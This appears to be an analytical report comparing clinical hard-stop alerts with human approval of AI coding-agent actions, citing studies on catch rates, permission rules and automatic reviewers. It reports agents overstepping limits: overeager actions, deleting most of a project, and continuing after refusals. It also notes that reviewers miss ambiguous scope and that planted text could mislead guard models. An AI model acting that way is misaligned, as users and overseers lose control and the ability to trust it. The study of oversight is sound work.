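A hard stop works even if the prescriber is not paying attention. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) also uses "hard stop" for alerts that let an action proceed if a third party agrees. The best-known trial tested an alert mainly of this kind at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Two of the researchers, Strom and Schinnar, describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

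The alert concerned the blood thinner warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. (The trial's journal abstract gives the number as 1,981.)

In the first group, a pop-up blocked the second drug and told the clinician that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first. Those who urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy or state that it was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did only seven times. Clinicians in the control group saw no pop-up, but pharmacists telephoned them about the risk of bleeding, as they had before the trial.

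The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the same drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the first group (57.2%) and after 20 of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians in the first group as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians re-entered 42.8% of orders in the first group and 86.5% in the control group, so the reordering rate was about half as high with the alert.

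The 10-minute limit may have exaggerated the difference. If a pharmacist called after 15 minutes and the clinician then cancelled the drug, the order would still have counted as a failure in the control group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The researchers checked monthly for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the hard-stop group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six of its planned seven months. Before the trial, the board had been so convinced the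 alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 experienced a delay or omission. That is too few cases to estimate the risk precisely. It is also unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because the researchers had not established how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The main measure also would have counted it as a success whether a doctor dropped an unnecessary antibiotic or gave up on a necessary one.

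The wording of the pop-up may have contributed to the delays. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic. The pop-up showed no obvious way to start warfarin in a patient who needed both drugs. A clearer exception might have prevented some delays, though it would also have made the alert easier to bypass.

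### What required reasons add

Instead of a hard stop, many hospitals let prescribers override an alert if they give a reason. Having to give a reason could make prescribers reconsider, and the reasons could help designers learn why people disagree with an alert.

There is little evidence that forcing prescribers to respond to an alert makes them think again. The Pennsylvania group ran a second trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, on orders that combined warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians did what the researchers wanted 25% of the time when they had to respond to the alert, and 28% with a commercial alert that required no response (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The two trials involved different drugs, but together they suggest that the hard stop in the first trial worked by blocking the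 order rather than by demanding an answer.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts can be useful to designers. In the 31 Boston-area practices, clinicians said they were moving the patient from one drug to the other in 42% of overrides, and that the patient was on long-term treatment with both in 21%, according to *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*. Designers can, for example, try to make the software recognise a planned switch.

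But people who must give a reason many times a day learn which answer is quickest. Physicians at the Birmingham hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an allergy alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common choice, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although these alerts were about allergies. Another 29.1% of overrides were marked "Chart Review: No action". Prescribers said the allergy information was wrong in only 0.4% of cases, even though about half of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received since the allergy was recorded.

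Such answers can also make alerts look more effective than they are. At the hospital in Medina, "Will Monitor as Recommended" was the most common reason, at 33%. Hussain and colleagues note that some researchers have counted this answer as accepting the alert. But records from the Boston primary care practices showed that prescribers often do not do the monitoring they promise.

Voluntary comments may be more informative, because people with nothing to say can stay silent and have no reason to invent an answer. The Ohio children's hospital added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its alerts and received 127 responses in six months, 70% of them critical. From these, the team learned that emergency doctors were receiving an alert meant only for ward staff, and quickly fixed it.

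### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best evidence here | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing alerts | Before-and-after counts, with large falls in volume | Losing an alert that was doing some good |
| Severity tiers | Two hospitals compared, with higher acceptance at the tiered one | People ignore the lowest tier, which may contain real dangers |
| Routing to pharmacists | Different studies compared, with higher acceptance of advice | More work for pharmacists, and possible delays |
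| Filtering with patient data | Past alerts analysed, with no test of suppression | Hiding a warning that the patient needs |
| Required reasons | Randomised trial of a required response, with no improvement | Extra clicks and misleading records |
| Hard stops | Randomised trial, with a large change in prescribing | Delaying or preventing necessary treatment |

Hard stops have the strongest evidence of changing behaviour, but they carry the most direct risk to patients. They make most sense for orders that are almost never right, with a fast way to get an exception for the rare patient who needs the order. Removing faulty alerts has weaker evidence but is a better place to start, because a hospital can measure what happens afterwards and restore an alert if necessary. Severity tiers and pharmacist review are reasonable next steps if the hospital checks how people respond to the lowest-tier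 alerts and how much work the pharmacists take on. Filters based on patient data could remove far more alerts, but hospitals should first test them on past cases that experts have judged. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert is the hardest of these measures to justify on safety grounds.

None of these studies showed that a remedy reduced harm to patients. Many before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable. Bell and colleagues found that only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies in their review had accounted for seasonal changes in prescribing. A hospital that adopts any of these remedies therefore needs to look for harm as well as count alerts. In Pennsylvania, the main result was a large improvement in prescribing, and the researchers used a separate monthly check to identify the four patients who had gone without treatment.

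## How people answer approval requests from AI agents

People approve almost every request they get from a coding agent. In the largest test so far, which Anthropic commissioned, 86% of participants approved a clearly dangerous command. People in two smaller experiments refused about half of the unwanted actions, but unwanted actions were much more common in those experiments, and the participants and tasks were different. Nobody has yet worked out how much each difference affected the refusal rate.

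### What users do with permission requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of requests in about five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to the automatic reviewer.

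The same program sometimes presents a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with commands as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. This is probably right, but rejection rates don't measure scrutiny. A user may reject a good plan to ask for one small change, and users can object to many more things in a plan than in a command that runs some tests.

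Most refusals of single commands may also have little to do with danger. Suppose one request in 100 were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, the rate in Anthropic's test. Dangerous commands would then account for only about 0.14 of the three refusals per 100 requests. The rest would be refusals of safe commands, perhaps because the user had thought of a better approach.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.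 The 97% figure doesn't include any actions that run this way.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle approval requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

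About 77% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all said they are more willing to grant read-only access, and 56% said they would never grant administrator access. If these volunteers described their own behaviour accurately, people could approve 97% of requests and still catch most of the serious dangers. But someone clicking through requests can only check a deletion more carefully if they notice that it is one.

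Users may also be unsure whether an agent has complied with a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

In Anthropic's planted-command test, described in the first section, 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from that.

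| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, or about 5%. If both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automatic reviewer alone. A person who knew that a command had already passed an automatic check might look at it even less carefully, or might look more carefully if such requests were rare.

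Sampling error is small with so many participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is roughly 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger concern because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Some may have approved a command that they would have refused on their own computer. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

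It is also unclear how much the participants knew about shell commands. They are described as "professional testers" in the article's text but as "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart. A software tester may never have had to judge whether a command would delete a database.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that the automatic reviewer would become the default. It had an obvious interest in a low figure for people and a high one for its software, although it hired an outside vendor to recruit the testers and record their answers. It also did not report how many safe commands the testers and the reviewer each stopped in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The setting may explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it would have to distort behaviour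 a great deal to explain all of it.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned people to long and short sessions or randomly chose when the dangerous command would appear.

Without random assignment, the decline could come from differences between people. Suppose 17% of testers read every request and the rest read none. The readers would work more slowly, so fewer of them would reach 50 requests. If they made up only 5% of the people who got that far, the catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less careful. Both explanations may be partly true. An experiment could distinguish between them by randomly assigning each person in advance to see the dangerous command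 as either the tenth request or the sixtieth.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a business's live database.

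Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the software flags manual and automatic sessions. Suppose it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule this out.

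Users also chose their own mode, and automatic review was not yet the default. In March the company had told them that the automatic reviewer was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the work in which a mistake could reach severity 7. The comparison is consistent with the automatic reviewer being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the planted commands, where human and automatic reviewers faced the same dangers.

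### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who do not work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach:

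- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was traveling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule allowed the assistant to act automatically, required it to ask first or prohibited the action.

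| | Asked about every action | Model decided when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time deciding and setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who were shown every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and refused only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They took about eight seconds per decision on average.

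The 59.6% measures how often participants held the assistant to its task, rather than how often they would have stopped something disastrous, since some of these actions are mild. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the call to the airport, which few people would mind. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68%. Some may also have decided they wanted the insurance, although nobody had asked for it.

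The group that wrote rules in advance blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model was 14.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four. This was understandable for spending or deleting, where a blanket rule would also have affected necessary actions. For private information, 23 people chose "ask", although "never" would not have blocked anything necessary. They could not know when they set the rule that the assistant would never need that information.

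When the assistant then asked, they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. Part of this difference could arise because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests, leaving less strict people to answer them. That can't explain the overall result of 39.6%, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Having written rules may have made people feel protected, or a request that followed their own rule may have seemed like a formality, but we can't tell from this experiment.

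Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had finished, which could have made the groups less comparable. But the result was similar without them, with a 25-point difference between the group with rules and the group that saw every action. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much they blocked.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

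A third experiment helps explain why people blocked 59.6% of unwanted actions in one study and 13.6% in another. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

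The researchers gave four groups of 20 people increasingly helpful versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
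| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last improvement could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points had a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The rise from 45% to 75.8% across all four versions is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that people approve many bad requests because the requests leave out what they need to know. But the fuller versions took about twice as long to answer, and people found them more demanding.

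Wording may therefore account for some of the gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command, and someone who rarely uses a shell may not understand even a command that an expert would call clearly dangerous.

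The share of bad requests probably matters too. For Yan's participants who saw every action, 7 in 18 requests were bad, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 requests. In Fleck and Mitroff's image searches, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher when targets were rare than when they were common. If rarity had the same effect on people reading requests, which is far from certain, it would explain less than half of the 46-point gap.

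People did not always make better decisions when a larger share of the requests were bad. When Yan's model chose what to ask about, 70% of the requests were overreach, but people blocked slightly less of the overreach than when the share was 39%. Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues used were bad, and people who saw the short description refused fewer of the bad ones than Yan's participants did. Bad requests were common in all of these groups, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when they are rare.

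Yan's task was also much shorter, at 18 actions in about 11 minutes, but this can't explain most of the gap because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions. The testers may have brought habits from earlier work with such tools, which would have made them less attentive from the first request.

Perhaps the most important difference is what participants thought they were there to do. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Before starting, they had answered questions about whether an assistant should buy optional extras, post publicly or read private messages without being told to. They later had to judge almost the same actions, so they were like people who had just been reminded what to look out for. Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and the requests interrupted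 their work. Real users of coding agents are in much the same position as those testers.

None of the three studies varied the share of bad requests, the length of the session or the participants' experience while keeping the rest constant. Hossain and colleagues varied the information, but only with half of the requests bad, and they recommend that future studies vary that share. Until one does, 13.6% is the most relevant estimate for rare dangers in coding, but nobody knows how much plainer wording or a clearer warning would raise it.

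### Rules and learned choices in place of requests

Many requests never reach a person because a standing permission rule already covers them. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 agent systems they examined let users write such rules. They warn that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that the systems offer no principled way to narrow it again. A rule may still be in force months after someone adds it, when the agent is working on something more important.

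In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that user review was a factor in 105, including 80 in which the user had let actions run without approval. In one case, a user turned off a program's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

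In 31 reports, the request did not show what the action would do to the user's files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. These reports overlap slightly with the 80, but the two failures are different, since clearer wording cannot help a user who has switched the requests off.

These reports cannot show how often either failure happens, because people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a refused command, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. They also do not establish why users stopped reading. Zhong and colleagues plausibly blame excessive and uninformative requests, but some people may have wanted the agent to work unattended.

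Software could instead predict a user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 200 people whether an imagined assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number to book a flight. A model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. If it answered only that quarter, the user would still have to answer the rest.

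The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always said yes would have matched people's decisions 69% of the time. Without any history of a user's choices, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With the full history, it still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. The researchers trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people had wanted to decide each time, which are probably harder to predict.

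Even a perfect prediction of a user's answers would repeat the user's mistakes. Some requests in this study were for data the task did not need. When participants recognised this, they refused 62.5% of the time, but when they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues object similarly to learning from past approvals in coding, because a person may have clicked "yes" repeatedly out of tiredness or hurry.

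### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer evaluates each action separately instead of copying the user's habits. By November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users therefore get few approval requests unless they change the setting.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, many actions never reached the reviewer. The software always allowed the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project folder, since users can usually undo those edits. For most other actions, a model read the user's messages and the agent's commands. It did not see the agent's explanations, so they could not lead it to a bad decision. The review started with a quick check that leaned towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsidered whatever the first had flagged.

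Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removed nearly all the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample consisted of actions an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it left out overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

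At these rates, most blocks would still be mistakes if dangerous actions were rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. These mistaken blocks take less of the user's time than the same number of false alerts would, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. The software prompts a person to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

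An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Among the 253 actions that changed something, the system missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of these actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

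Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Ordinary work contains many easier decisions. But the contrast shows that an automatic reviewer's catch rate, like a person's, depends on the cases it reviews. The 89% that Anthropic reported in August came from testing a later version on plainly dangerous commands, so it does not show that the reviewer has improved at judging unclear permissions.

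A reviewer could pass decisions it is unsure about to the user, as the model in Yan's experiment did. That model referred all seven overreach actions and only three of the eleven necessary ones to the participants, but they approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten actions instead would have stopped the overreach, but the user would have gone without the ride to the airport.

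## How often an AI agent can usefully ask for approval

If people approve many of the unwanted actions that software picks out for them, an agent needs a good reason to interrupt them. Research on alerts suggests an argument for interrupting less:

1. People catch fewer dangers when the messages that demand their attention are frequent or mostly needless.
2. Approval requests resemble alerts in the relevant respects.
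3. Agents can drop some requests, or handle them in another way, without adding more risk than they remove.

Agents should therefore ask both less often and more selectively. An agent that skipped half its requests at random would ask less often, but the rest would be just as likely to be needless.

### Whether frequent requests make people miss more

The main objection is that nobody has shown this for approval requests. No experiment has randomly varied how many requests people see in a long working session. Anthropic observed the catch rate fall from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, but this could reflect differences between the testers. In Yan's experiment, people who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, while people who were asked about only ten actions blocked 53.9%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign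 that fewer requests helped.

However, 18 decisions in about 11 minutes may be too few to wear anyone down. People can also miss threats because threats are rare, even when they aren't tired, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-ray images of baggage look at fewer objects when threats are rare. If reading commands is similar, even a rested reader could catch fewer unsafe requests after a long run of safe ones.

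This is a reason to remove requests that are very unlikely to involve a danger, but not those that are as likely as the rest to involve one. If the frequency of requests and the rarity of dangers turned out not to affect people reading commands, the argument for removing requests would have to rest on the time they take, which is a weaker reason.

### Whether approval requests are enough like alerts

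A prescriber has trained for years to judge drugs, but the user of an agent may not know what a command does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of software practitioners said they fully understood what their agents were doing, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Even experts can lack the knowledge they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give the example of an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. Someone who can't recognise a danger will miss it however few requests there are, so clearer wording may help them more than fewer requests would.

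Users also review commands an agent wrote, whereas doctors get alerts about their own orders, so users may find it easier to refuse. But the user wants the task finished, and a refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review work they benefit from, which is impossible for people who run their own agents.

Many agent actions are easier to reverse than medical ones. For example, a programmer can usually restore the earlier version of a file that an agent has changed. Agents can therefore drop a larger share of their approval requests than hospitals can of their alerts, as long as they still ask before taking irreversible actions.

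Finally, a doctor with a patient in the room has to answer an alert at once, while a user can answer an approval request later and so may review it more carefully. But the agent may do nothing while it waits, so a request made at midnight could delay its work until morning.

These differences are large enough that a hospital's override rate shouldn't be applied to agents, although habit and overload can still affect their users. The alert research is more useful as a source of possible causes and remedies to test.

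### Whether agents can safely drop some requests

Software that decides which approval requests to drop will make mistakes, and it may drop a request that mattered. Claude Code's automatic reviewer often made mistakes when Ji and colleagues gave it tasks with unclear limits. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who misleads an agent with planted text may be able to mislead the model guarding it in the same way.

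Danger can also build up over several steps, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor and the raw invoices. A filter that checked only the last step would probably let the file through, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

Dropping a request adds risk only from the dangerous actions that the person would have caught. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and only about 5% of those that the automatic reviewer missed. Almost any reasonable safeguard in place of the request could offset that added risk.

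Claude Code's reviewer is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command personally. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel and a chance to undo the action afterwards. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, so it can connect the auditor's file with the raw invoices. It detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke a user's restrictions. For one agent, blocking what the monitor flagged reduced the share of harmful effects that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%.

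People can also intervene without waiting for a request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

This reply is somewhat uncomfortable because the worse people are at reviewing, the easier it becomes to justify not asking them. Poor reviewing is a good reason to replace an ineffective check, but it doesn't justify letting dangerous actions run without one.

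### What one request is worth

The earlier rule for deciding whether to check an alert compared the expected harm prevented with the cost of checking. An approval request has another cost, because people sometimes refuse a safe action. The value of one request is then:

pqL − c − (1 − p)rW

- p is the chance that the action is dangerous.
- q is the catch rate.
- L is the harm that a refusal avoids.
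- c is the cost of reviewing the request.
- r is the share of safe actions that people refuse by mistake.
- W is the cost of each mistaken refusal.

If the user can undo an action, L is only the effort of undoing it plus any damage done before then. L may be close to zero for an edit to a file with a backup, and very large for the same edit to a live database.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of which is dangerous and would waste 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. A review takes 8 seconds, the average in Yan's experiment when people saw every action. People mistakenly refuse 3% of safe actions, and each mistake wastes 2 minutes. If the agent asks about every action and people catch 5% of dangerous actions, each request saves an average of 0.25 minutes but takes about 0.19 minutes, for a net saving of only about 3 seconds.

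Now suppose a filter chooses ten actions and includes the dangerous one 80% of the time, and people catch 17% of the dangers they see. Each request then has an 8% chance of concerning the dangerous action and a net value of more than 13 minutes. The expected harm prevented per request is 54 times greater than before. Choosing more suspicious actions accounts for a factor of 16, and the better catch rate for a factor of only 3.4. Choosing the right actions to send for approval can therefore matter more than reducing the reviewer's fatigue.

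### A session of 200 actions

Asking about all 200 actions gives a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Asking about ten chosen by a filter gives a 17% chance multiplied by the chance that the dangerous action is among them. Filtering is therefore better if the ten include the dangerous action more than 29% of the time (0.05/0.17). Ten actions picked at random would include it 5% of the time, so the filter has to be about six times better than chance.

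A filter that selected the dangerous action for approval 80% of the time would raise the chance of stopping it to 13.6%, nearly three times the chance if the agent asked about everything. But the action would still go ahead in more than six sessions out of seven.

The 29% threshold depends heavily on the two catch rates:

| Assumption | Catch rate when asked about 200 | Catch rate when asked about ten | Filter must include the danger more than |
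|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 17% | 29% of the time |
| People catch 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that | 8% | 17% | 47% |
| Clearer wording helps with the ten requests | 5% | 30% | 17% |
| Frequency makes no difference | 13.6% | 13.6% | Impossible (can only tie, at 100%) |
| Rates from Yan's experiment | 59.6% | 53.9% | Impossible |

The second row is probably fairer than the original example, because the 5% comes from testers who had already seen at least 50 requests, while a danger among 200 actions could appear at any point. The last two rows reverse the ranking, because a filter that can't improve the reviewer's catch rate can only reduce the number of dangers caught. Yan's participants saw 18 actions, not 200, so the last row assumes their catch rates would hold over a much longer session.

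The ranking also reverses if dangerous actions are common. If 40 of the 200 actions were dangerous, asking about everything would stop two of them on average. Asking only ten times would stop at most 1.7 on average, even if all ten requests were about dangerous actions. People would probably be more alert if danger were this common, which would help both policies.

The shorter list saves time. On the figures above, reviewing 200 requests takes about 27 minutes and mistaken refusals waste another 12, while ten requests take about 2 minutes in all. Once this time is counted, the filter in the original example needs to include the dangerous request only about 8% of the time for the shorter list to be the better choice. If frequency made no difference to the catch rate, the filter would need to include it 73% of the time. When the possible harm is far greater than two days' work, the time hardly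 matters and the thresholds return to those in the table.

The software could also block all ten flagged actions without asking. With the 80% filter, this would stop the danger 80% of the time instead of 13.6%. Blocking would be better than asking unless each safe action blocked wasted more than about 72 minutes. Asking makes more sense if the task depends on some of the flagged actions, or if the reviewer is much better than Anthropic's testers were.

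*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a more gradual decline in a reviewer's reliability. A model gave each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and the reviewer saw those above a threshold. Depending on the version, the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 10, 25 or 50 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

With a limit of 25 reliable reviews, referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best threshold referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a limit of 50, the best threshold referred 72% of actions. These percentages are not a guide for real agents, because Turan chose difficult cases and classed 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking. Turan also acknowledges that the finding that too many requests reduce safety follows from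 the assumed decline. The simulation shows how the best number of requests would depend on a reviewer's endurance, but it does not measure how much endurance people have.

### Requests for a preference, consent or a sign-off

The calculation so far assumes that requests exist to catch errors. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives other reasons to involve a person, including the need for human authority and the need to clarify what the user wants. Such requests can be worth making even if people almost never refuse.

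When an agent asks about a preference, both answers may be safe. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some users would want and others would not. Wang and colleagues point out that even a perfect model can't supply information the user never gave. They cite a study of software tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success by up to 74%.

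Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting and asking fits these questions well. If the agent is 95% sure which hotel the user wants, and a wrong booking takes 30 minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 1.5 minutes of fixing. The question takes one minute, so it is worth asking even though the user will agree with the agent 19 times out of 20.

Consent is different because the person may be entitled to decide regardless of the calculation's result. Suppose 99 users in 100 would let an assistant search their private messages for a flight time. An assistant that never asked would spare 99 people a click and read one person's messages against their wishes. Many people would object to this even if the search did no further harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to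 be asked each time.

A sign-off identifies who is answerable for a decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that helps a bank assess small-business loans but leaves the final decision to a credit officer. Even if the officer approved 98% of the agent's recommendations, the sign-off would still be useful because the bank and the borrower would know who made the decision. But if the bank leaves the officer no time to read the file, the officer takes the blame for a decision they had no real control over.

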